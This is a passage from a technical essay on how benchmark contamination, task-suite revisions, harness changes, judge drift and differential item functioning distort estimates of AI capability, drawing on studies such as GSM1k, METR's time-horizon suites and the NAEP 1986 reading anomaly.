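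Subtracting p from the score gives the inflation, c(m − p), which is 0.105 here. It depends on m − p because a leak helps only with items the system would otherwise have failed. Strong systems therefore gain little. If p is 0.93 and m is 0.97, the same 30% leak adds about 0.01. A leak that affects all systems equally also shrinks the differences between their scores, from 0.20 to 0.14 for two systems with p = 0.60 and p = 0.80.

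The score alone cannot separate p from c. With m fixed at 0.95, each of these combinations gives a score of 0.705:

| Leaked share c | Accuracy on unseen items p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 |
| 0.10 | 0.678 |
| 0.30 | 0.600 |
| 0.50 | 0.460 |

Collecting more answers does not help separate p, c and m if the evaluator doesn't know which items leaked and every item is equally likely to have leaked. Each answer is then correct with probability q = (1 − c)p + cm, and the likelihood of k correct answers out of n is qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, which depends on p, c and m only through q. If two combinations of p, c and m give the same q, no set of answers can change the ratio of their probabilities from its prior value. Repeated attempts at each item help little, because a system may answer an item correctly every time either because the item leaked or because it is easy.

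Chai and colleagues cite estimates of c ranging from 1% to 45% for more than 15 language models on six popular benchmarks. How tightly an evaluator can bound p then depends on what else they are willing to assume.

Talwar's impossibility result, described earlier, is a more general form of this problem. A developer could build a system that has memorised the right answers to the test and fails everywhere else, and its answers on the test would be identical to an expert's. Talwar also shows that, for some kinds of problem, an evaluator who can query the system on new inputs needs only a small number of queries to estimate its accuracy. He compares such queries with the existing practice of shuffling the answer options of multiple-choice questions, which has significantly lowered performance on several language and vision benchmarks. Shuffling can expose a system that memorised the letter of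 the right answer, but it may not expose one that memorised the content. The small effect of paraphrasing in Chai and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing the wording does not expose such a system either.

The formula also assumes that the unseen items on the old test are representative of fresh ones, which is false if the easiest or most widely discussed items leaked first. And it assumes that the leak doesn't affect performance on unseen items, which was roughly true for MMLU in that experiment but clearly false for TruthfulQA.

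### Rebuilding the test

The most direct way to learn p is to write new items to the same specification and test the system on those. The difference between the two scores is then

old score − new score = c(m − p) + d

where p is accuracy on the old items without exposure, and d is how much easier the old items are than the new ones. Only the first term is contamination.

Differences in difficulty between old and new tests matter a great deal in the best-known early study, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Overfitting, meaning that researchers had gradually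 tuned their models to the old test images, could also lower accuracy on new images, but the most heavily tuned models should then have lost the most. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test went with more than one point on the new one.

According to Talwar, later research on image models found the same strong relationship between old and new scores, and many researchers took this as evidence that decades of reusing test sets had done little harm. He adds that a stable ranking is enough for choosing between methods but not for estimating how well a model performs. An evaluator who used the old ImageNet score to estimate accuracy on the new images would have been wrong by more than ten points.

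In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to language models by building GSM1k, a copy of the popular benchmark GSM8K, which consists of word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Human annotators wrote the problems without using language models. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded any problem whose answers disagreed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every check, and 1,205 remained after the team matched the distribution of answer sizes to GSM8K's.

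Much of the work on GSM1k went into keeping d close to zero. When annotators tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People given 15 minutes to solve as many problems as possible solved an average of 4.36 from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed scored about the same on both. If anything, the GSM1k problems were slightly easier, so a lower score on GSM1k is unlikely to be due to harder problems.

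Some systems scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the leading systems of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. A consistent drop across a family is better evidence than any single result, because chance alone could explain many of the smaller gaps. At 60% accuracy, the 95% margin for the difference between two tests of about 1,200 problems is roughly ±4 points.

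The leading systems may have seen GSM8K even though their gaps were small, because the mixture formula predicts almost no inflation when p is close to m, whatever the value of c. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company removed test problems from the training data of its largest model alone. A gap also does not mean that a system has only memorised answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

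Zhang and colleagues tested whether leaked test problems caused the gaps by measuring how much probability each system assigned to the text of the GSM8K test set. Systems tend to assign more probability to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this probability and the size of the gap was 0.36, which is consistent with some memorisation but leaves much unexplained. Math-Shepherd, a model with one of the largest gaps, assigned relatively low probability to the test text. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although they assigned high probability to the test text and their published training data contain a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also cause a gap by training on data that resemble the benchmark, or by using benchmark scores to choose which version of a system to release.

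Choosing among versions of a system by their test scores can inflate the reported score even if no version has seen a test item. Each version's score depends partly on luck, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version is also selecting for luck, which will not recur on new items.

At least one family of language models has since been openly trained on data similar to a benchmark's test problems. OLMo 2, whose training data are public, was trained on GSM8K's training problems in its final stages of training, and the test problems were reserved for evaluation. By the definition used here, a high score on the test problems shows capability on arithmetic word problems of this kind, but is weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning in general.

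GSM1k itself could not stay private. Testing a commercial system means sending it the questions, so Zhang and colleagues held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025.

### Contamination in current benchmarks

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified has both contamination and faulty scoring. Its tasks are real problems from open-source software projects, and automatic tests check whether a system's fix works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, the audit found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined the 138 tasks that systems often failed (27.6% of the benchmark) and found that at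 least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The flawed tests lower scores and the leaks raise them, so scores could be too high or too low overall. The two faults may also interact, because when a task's tests accept only one form of the fix, a capable programmer may fail while a system that remembers the original fix can pass. If so, the last few points near the top of the table would depend more on memory than the average point does. The audit deliberately covered tasks that systems tend to fail, so its 59.4% should not be applied to the other tasks.

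Writing new items for every benchmark is expensive, and a cheaper test uses release dates. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. Systems released before the competition in February 2025 could not have trained on its problems, but later ones could. For comparison, the researchers used MATH-500, an older benchmark that every system in the sample could have seen. They fitted

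log-odds of AIME score = α + β × (log-odds of MATH-500 score) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0)

γ is positive if later systems do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores predict. Among 90 systems with overlapping MATH-500 scores, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang, Jin and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflation but did not rule out modest effects.

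If the test was two-sided, a p-value of 0.15 puts the estimate about 1.4 standard errors above zero. A 95% interval would then run from somewhat below zero to more than twice the estimate, so the result is compatible with no effect and with one large enough to matter in practice.

Even a clearly positive γ would have several possible explanations. For example, later systems may have had more training on competition problems, which would also help them with fresh ones. Inflation on AIME could also be hidden if later systems had seen more of MATH-500, because their inflated MATH-500 scores would make the predicted AIME scores too high. The design can detect a shift between the two benchmarks, but establishing its cause requires evidence other than the scores.

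### Detecting exposure from a system's behaviour

Other methods check for signs that a system has already seen the test text, without using its scores. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three of these methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The methods were correct in 201 (60%) of 335 cases where the researchers knew whether the training data included the text.

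LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect text with a reference set that was certainly not in the model's training data. It calculates several measures of how well the model predicts each passage, combines them, and tests statistically whether the suspect set as a whole is more predictable to the model than the reference set. It pools many passages because the signal from a single one is too noisy. The method assumes that the two sets come from the same distribution, so that any systematic difference must be due to training.

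This assumption holds in a controlled setting. Zarzecki and colleagues first used the Pythia models, whose training corpus is public, and only 2,000 documents per dataset to imitate the size of a benchmark. Dataset Inference was right in 28 of 32 cases and produced no false positives.

The same method failed on OLMo 2, whose developers had trained it on the training problems of GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. With each benchmark's test items as the reference set, Dataset Inference flagged exposure to the training items of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes. The three GSM8K results were correct, but the six for MMLU and DROP were false positives. The probable cause is distribution shift. A benchmark's training and test items may differ in difficulty or style, and the method treats this difference as evidence of exposure.

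The value of a positive result depends on how much more often it occurs after exposure than without it. In these nine cases it always occurred, so the likelihood ratio was 1 and a positive result gave no evidence of exposure. The sample is small and comes from a single model family, but any auditor who lacks a matched set of unseen items cannot tell familiarity from a difference in style.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference generates its own unseen reference text by training a small language model on part of the suspect text and using it to write artificial continuations. It then tests whether the audited model's responses help distinguish real passages from artificial ones, beyond what the text itself reveals. With only 2,000 documents, the artificial text was so poor that a classifier given only the text could separate the two with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which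 left little for the audited model's responses to add. On the Pythia models, the method was right in 12 of 32 cases and missed every dataset they had trained on.

When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on almost the full datasets, the AUC fell to about 0.55 and the number of correct answers rose to 23 of 32. The method therefore works better with enough text, but benchmarks don't have enough, and the GSM8K test set was too small for the method to run at all. On OLMo 2, it did best of the three methods, with 13 of 18 answers correct, but 12 of those were "no" answers on data the model had not seen, which a method that always answers "no" would also have got right.

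CoDeC, the third method, puts another item from the same dataset before each item and checks whether the model becomes more or less confident. The added example usually helps with unfamiliar data because it shows the format and vocabulary, but it tends to be useless or distracting if the model already knows the dataset. The contamination score is the share of items on which confidence falls, and a score above 0.8 counts as a detection. On the Pythia models, CoDeC reported exposure in all 32 cases and was right in 16. On average, it can distinguish large training corpora from benchmarks that developers use only for evaluation, but it cannot distinguish a benchmark's training items from its test items. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using it to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers.

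Zarzecki and colleagues made such a comparison for commercial developers' open-weight models. Google's Gemma 3 was the only family that Dataset Inference did not flag on GSM8K's training problems, and it also had lower CoDeC scores than Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. They infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on those problems. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Dataset Inference missed one medical benchmark's training items in every medical model that had trained on them.

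The study ran each method with default settings, so careful tuning might improve the results. But all three methods need the probabilities a model assigns to text, which providers of closed systems often withhold. Even a perfect detector of this kind would only establish that c is greater than zero, whereas the capability estimate depends on c(m − p). Real exposure can leave a score almost unchanged, as it did for the Llemma models.

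Song and colleagues propose an audit that needs only a system's answers. One copy of the system passes each question to a second copy, which answers it. In the control condition, the first copy passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy condition, several copies each delete, rewrite and garble parts of the question, and the answering copy sees their combined output. Damaging a question should not make it easier, so they interpret higher scores in the noisy condition as a sign that the fragments triggered recall of memorized test items. They report such gains in several systems.

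This gain is weak evidence of contamination. The audit used only 100 questions, so a few answers can produce a noticeable gain. Several rewrites of a question may also help a system that has never seen it, because one may be clearer than the original or reveal part of the solution. Repeating the experiment on unpublished questions would measure the gain without prior exposure.

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection cannot yet replace knowledge of the training data. Developers have that knowledge, so outsiders' ability to assess contamination depends on how much of it developers disclose.

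### Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's public tasks

It is hard to tell from scores alone whether a system has seen the test, as a result from METR's time-horizon suite shows. Most of the suite is private, but the descriptions and solutions of 34 of its 228 tasks are public, with a request not to train on them. When METR recalculated the 50% horizons without these tasks, most changed by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. After METR's correction for noisy task lengths, its horizon without the public tasks is 5 hours 20 minutes, still about 30% below the corrected figure for the full suite.

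Almost all of the gap comes from RE-Bench, five public tasks in AI research engineering. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts at four of these tasks. On the same four, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

Contamination would produce a jump like this one, which appears only on public tasks. However, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. METR suspects instead that the model has a real strength that happened to coincide with a few influential tasks. The RE-Bench tasks involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 also does particularly well on other tasks of this type in Anthropic's own tests.

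The evidence favours METR's explanation, though not conclusively. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but its denial is specific and would be embarrassing if false. Simple checks for memorisation can miss paraphrased material and cannot rule out training on similar optimisation problems. Such training would also explain the good results on Anthropic's other optimisation tasks, and the improvement would then be a real capability on tasks of that type.

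The private-only figure of 7 hours 11 minutes is not necessarily the cleaner estimate, because leaving out the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task and so changes the mix of tasks as well as the exposure. If Opus 4.6 had seen the solutions, the private-only figure is closer to its capability, but if it is good at optimisation, that figure comes from a set with fewer of the tasks it does best. Pass rates on the existing suite would be the same in either case. Unpublished optimisation tasks of similar length could distinguish the two, since Opus 4.6 should do about as well on them as on RE-Bench if the skill is real, and noticeably worse if it had seen the answers.

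## Drift: when the test itself changes

An AI system's score can change even when the system is the same and no test items have leaked, because the tasks, the harness, the grader or the way the items behave has drifted.

The effect of each change on an estimate is easier to see if we extend the IRT formula to include grading errors:

chance that the grader passes a trial = e + (1 − e − f) × σ(θ − b)

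As before, θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The grader accepts a wrong answer with probability e and rejects a right one with probability f. Most published estimates leave out e and f, implicitly setting both to zero. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the observed passes and failures. An evaluator who compares scores from different dates usually assumes that every term has kept its meaning, and each source of drift violates a different part of that assumption.

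| What changes | What it breaks in the likelihood |
|---|---|
| The set of tasks | The items no longer come from one population, so the average over them is a different estimand |
| The harness | θ is a system's ability under one harness, and the evaluator treats two such abilities as one |
| The grader | e and f change, so the same answers produce different passes and failures |
| The behaviour of unchanged items | b differs between test dates or between groups of systems |

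### Time Horizon 1 and 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with the current one, TH1.1. It removed 15 of the 170 old tasks, added 73 new ones and updated 53 of those it kept. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of how long the task takes a human, and 13 got both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite, or 45%, are unchanged from the old one. METR generally removed or revised a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or a system could easily pass it by exploiting the scoring.

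METR then estimated the horizons of 14 systems again. These figures predate the March 2026 correction of its penalty.

| System | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
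| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

On the new suite, estimated horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which means horizons grow by a factor of about 6.9 a year instead of 4.6. The horizons of GPT-5 and the November 2023 version of GPT-4 are four doublings apart on the old suite and almost six on the new one, although neither system changed.

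METR's formula measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, so adding long tasks does not in itself change a system's horizon. The horizon changes if the new tasks are easier or harder for AI systems than old tasks of the same length, or if METR revises the human times. If short tasks became harder for their length and long tasks easier, the horizons of weak systems would fall and those of strong systems would rise, which matches the table. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall and therefore worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated".

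The case for the new suite is strong. The suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval also fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest.

The change is small next to the uncertainty about any one recent system, but it matters for forecasts. A horizon of 5 hours would take about 496 days to reach 40 hours at the old rate, compared with 392 days at the new rate. METR notes that the new doubling time lies inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that this is weak reassurance because the interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

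The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days with either suite. This agreement is not independent evidence of stability, because METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used the old estimates for those models in both trends.

### Edited and corrected items

The 40 tasks with new definitions may also have changed in difficulty. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, about 20 times per problem, in ways meant to leave the answer unchanged, and tested eight open-weight models on them. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K arithmetic problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

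These extremes exaggerate the effect of a single edit, because each is the best or worst of many attempts. Language models also wrote the rewordings, checked them and graded the answers, and the researchers did not compare the results with human judgement. If one rewording in 30 were faulty or misgraded, independently of the others, about half of problems with 20 rewordings would contain at least one such error. The experiment is still a reason to treat an edited task as a new item, since answers changed in both directions and nobody could have predicted the net effect from the edit alone.

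Correcting a benchmark can change the items and the grading together. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which revised the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. The wider update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026.

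Those percentages come from different tests, but the correction cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the best system at launch solved all the faulty ones but was marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, its corrected score would still have been below 50%. A difference of a few points between one system's score on the old set and another's on the new set would be much harder to interpret.

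### A new harness

When METR introduced the new tasks, it also switched from Vivaria, test software it had built, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran three systems on both sets of tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. The table gives the systems' horizons in minutes.

| System | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
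|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Moving o3 from Vivaria to Inspect lowered its horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised its horizon by 23% in Vivaria and by 53% in Inspect. The effect of moving to Inspect therefore depends on which tasks are used, and vice versa, though part of the variation is luck because o3 had to make new attempts for every combination.

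METR concludes that the harness accounts for a relatively small share of the changes between TH1 and TH1.1, since the two harnesses gave nearly the same horizons on the new tasks. On the old tasks, the five systems METR compared showed larger differences, but in no consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, while Opus 4.5's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. When METR compared average success task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, probably because its prompts and tools suited them slightly better. A harness effect that differs between systems can change their ranking, and subtracting the same constant from every score would not remove it.

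The effect can be much larger. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. According to its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the system scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which works the same way for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text the system can draw on while it works.

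The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other systems, which is sensible because the Standard harness gives no provider special software. But 99.9% is the better estimate for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's context features. The two scores estimate different quantities because a capability is defined under stated conditions, including the harness. A trend line that used the Standard harness for earlier systems and OpenAI's context features for Astra would count a 37-point gain from better software as progress in the underlying model.

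### A changed judge

Evaluators often use another language model as the judge when no answer key can determine whether an answer is good. The provider of that model may update it without notice. Suppose that 60% of a system's answers are right, and that the judge rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, so it passes 59% of all answers. If an update makes it reject 15% of right answers, the pass rate falls to 53%. An evaluator who still assumes the old error rates will estimate that about 53% of the answers are right, instead of 60%.

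*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that humans have already scored, to tell whether the judge or the system has changed. The current judge regularly rescores one of these anchors, and the monitor records the gap between the judge's score and the human score. Only a change in the judge can change this gap, because the anchors stay the same even if the system's new answers get worse.

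Individual gaps vary, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when the average has moved. Li uses a betting scheme. The monitor starts with a notional wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

1 + λ × (how far this gap lies from the original average, in the direction of the bet)

The stake λ depends only on earlier observations. If the judge has not changed, the expected multiplier is 1, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, an evaluator who raises an alarm when wealth reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, no matter how often they check. Li runs one bet for each scoring criterion in each direction and raises the threshold to allow for the number of bets.

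A fall in the system's own scores triggers a separate alarm. If the anchor alarm comes first, or soon enough after the score alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed. If only the score alarm goes off, or the anchor alarm comes much later, the verdict is that the system changed.

Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. The method gave the correct verdict in all 60 runs after a switch from one Gemini model to another, and in 110 of 120 runs after a change to a stricter scoring prompt. By contrast, repeating an ordinary significance test after every observation, a common industry practice, produced false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

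The method has two main limits. First, a stricter judge also lowers the system's scores, so if the monitor checks anchors too rarely, the system alarm may come well before the anchor alarm and lead to the wrong verdict. Second, when both alarms occur close together, the rule attributes the problem to the judge without determining whether the system also changed.

Detecting a change in the judge is also easier than correcting for it. Zhang and Yang (*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, 2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They used 48 proposals as anchors, half of them chosen as clearly sound or clearly flawed, and compared the results with those from a larger pool selected without regard to flaws. The shifts below are in standard deviations.

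| Judge | Shift on anchors | Shift on the pool | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

If a new judge is uniformly stricter or more lenient, an evaluator can convert old scores to new ones with a single curve. This fails if the judge has started to weigh soundness, evidence or novelty differently, because two proposals with the same old score may get different new ones. Zhang and Yang found that a single curve corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how much proposals' scores shifted. Some of the changes in the top 30% are noise, since a judge does not always repeat its own scores.

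No such correction could fix the new Mistral judge. It gave 93% of the pool the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each proposal. The problem depended partly on the prompt, since paraphrasing it restored some of the spread in scores. It did not appear when the same judge reviewed code.

The Gemma result shows a limit of Li's approach. Gemma's shift on the anchors was almost three times its shift on the pool, where the interval included zero. The anchors correctly showed that the judge had changed, but using their average to adjust other scores would have overcorrected them. In the formula above, e and f therefore depend on the item, so estimates from one set of answers may not apply to another.

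### The 1986 reading anomaly

Educational testers faced these problems decades earlier. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tracks what US students know over time by testing samples of them. Between its 1984 and 1986 reading tests, scores rose slightly among 13-year-olds but fell so much among 9- and 17-year-olds that officials delayed the results (Rothman, 1988, *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*).

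*The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control as causes of the drop in reading scores. Several features of the assessment had changed since 1984, and the researchers could not rule out that one or more of these changes had caused the drop, or estimate the size of the effect from the existing data.

*NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that a panel of 15 experts appointed by the US Education Department also blamed the test. Students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers in particular. The 1984 scores may also have been unusually high, because a temporary rise in dropouts would have removed weak students from the sample of 17-year-olds. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne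 Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and that a shift away from phonics may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a drop.

NAEP then tested students again in 1988 to check whether the decline was real. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analysed the results. According to Rothman (1990), in *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, the analysis concluded that reading proficiency had fallen slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its earlier level by 1988. The large drops probably arose because the 1986 test placed questions from 1984 in a different context. The report included the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure", but also called the results "not fully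 understood". Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, later attributed the drop only "in part" to changes in item order and context.

IRT assumes local independence. NCES, the US statistics agency responsible for NAEP, defines this as the assumption that a student's answers depend only on the student's knowledge of the area. The assumption is false if an item's place in the booklet also affects the answers. The item's difficulty b then changes with its position, even though its text stays the same.

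Officials suspected the test because a nation's reading ability was very unlikely to fall so far in two years. Haertel saw a danger in this reasoning, since an assessment is of little use if people look for another explanation whenever its results are surprising. AI evaluators can rely on this reasoning much less, because large real gains between systems are common.

AI evaluators have an advantage over human testing programs because they can give a new test to an old system. METR could give its new tasks to GPT-4, whereas nobody could give the new test to the 9-year-olds of 1984. One GPT-4 version's estimated time horizon fell by 57%, but this could not be a real decline because that version had not changed. However, METR retested only 14 of the 33 systems in its original estimates, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

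After 1986, NAEP split into two assessments. As Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, the main assessment could change with the curriculum, while a separate long-term trend assessment kept the same booklets and procedures. The main assessment covers many more subjects, and the two sets of results are not directly comparable even in the subjects they share. The split eased a conflict that *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes as fundamental: a test becomes outdated unless it is revised, but it has to stay the same to measure change.

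### Unchanged items that change in difficulty

A test can drift even when its questions stay the same. Kolen discusses Zwick's example of a question about acid rain that appeared in NAEP's science assessments in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news more often and not because students had become better at science. Questions can also become harder as their content goes out of date.

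Educational testers use the term item parameter drift when an item's difficulty, or another of its parameters, changes over time for people of the same ability. If the statistical model keeps the old difficulty, the drift appears as a change in ability. Suppose a test has 50 items and a system has an even chance of solving each one. If ten of the items become easier by one unit on the logistic scale, the expected score rises from 50% to about 55%. A model with fixed difficulties would then raise the ability estimate by nearly 0.2 units, although the system would do no better on the other 40 items.

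For AI systems, contamination is one cause of item parameter drift. As solutions spread online, an item becomes easier for systems trained on later data. The earlier comparison of AIME 2025 with MATH-500 was a test for such a shift. Training on similar tasks can also make an item easier.

Testing successive systems on the same items does not by itself reveal this drift. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of four open-weight model lines on the same 200 items from each of five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores rose or fell by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, compared with about 2 points in a simulation with no real change. On TruthfulQA, the Qwen line's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3%, then fell to 24.7%.

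The score drift that Fan and colleagues report mostly reflects performance differences between models with the same brand name, which a benchmark should detect. The design cannot separate a change in the systems from a change in how the items work. The harness may also have contributed, because it cut off every answer at 64 tokens, even when the prompt asked for reasoning first. A newer model could lose points just because it reasons at greater length. The result still supports the paper's advice to test each new release instead of carrying over its predecessor's score.

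### Items that favour one family of systems

An item's difficulty can also differ between groups at the same time. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of solving an item. A difference in success rates alone is not DIF, because one group may be more able.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between families of language models, such as Llama and Qwen. With b again standing for difficulty, their formula is equivalent to

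chance of success = σ(η − b + δ)

Here η summarises a system's skills on several dimensions, as they bear on the item. The researchers estimated it from patterns in all the answers without using family names. δ is the advantage or disadvantage that a family has on an item after adjusting for η. If δ differs widely between families, the item has high DIF.

They used published answers from thousands of open-weight models on five benchmarks. To avoid choosing items and judging their effect with the same data, they split the models into two halves, keeping each publisher's models together. They used one half to find the 50% of items with the least DIF, preserving the original balance of subjects and difficulty levels, and ranked the models in the other half on those items. Then they swapped the halves. For comparison, they also ranked the models on 1,000 random sets of items with the same size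 and balance.

The overall rankings hardly changed, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs from different families switching order. Pairs whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point of each other switched much more often.

| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Order reversed on low-DIF items | Order reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
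| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order on the full benchmark predicted the order on low-DIF items little better than chance. The random selections show that a shorter test explains only part of the change in order, except on WinoGrande, where it explains all of it. Family differences do not explain all of the rest, because on the other four benchmarks near-tied pairs within a family also switched order about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random ones. For pairs from different families, this excess was 7 to 18 points larger.

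The low-DIF ranking may not be the more accurate one. A family may do unusually well on an item because the item leaked, because its wording resembles the family's training data, or because the developer taught a real skill that η does not capture. Removing a leaked item would improve the estimate, but removing one that tests a real skill could worsen it. Zheng and Yang therefore do not call high-DIF items unfair, and they found no family that benefited consistently across benchmarks. But when two systems swap places depending on which half of the questions an evaluator uses, a lead of less than one point on the full set is little evidence that one is more capable.

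## What the posterior does when every hypothesis is false

A leak, a revised task suite or a new judge can make every hypothesis in an evaluator's model class false. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior, which usually narrows as the evaluator collects more answers. Statisticians have worked out what it narrows to, mostly for cases where the process generating the data doesn't change.

### The pseudo-true value

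Taking logarithms turns the likelihood from a product into a sum, with one term for each answer: the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave that answer. If the answers are independent and come from one fixed process, the average of these terms approaches a fixed number for each hypothesis. The lead of the hypothesis with the highest average therefore grows in proportion to the number of answers. The prior's contribution stays fixed, so it matters less as the number of answers grows.

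The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far a hypothesis falls short of the best possible average:

D(θ) = average of [log p₀(y) − log p(y | θ)]

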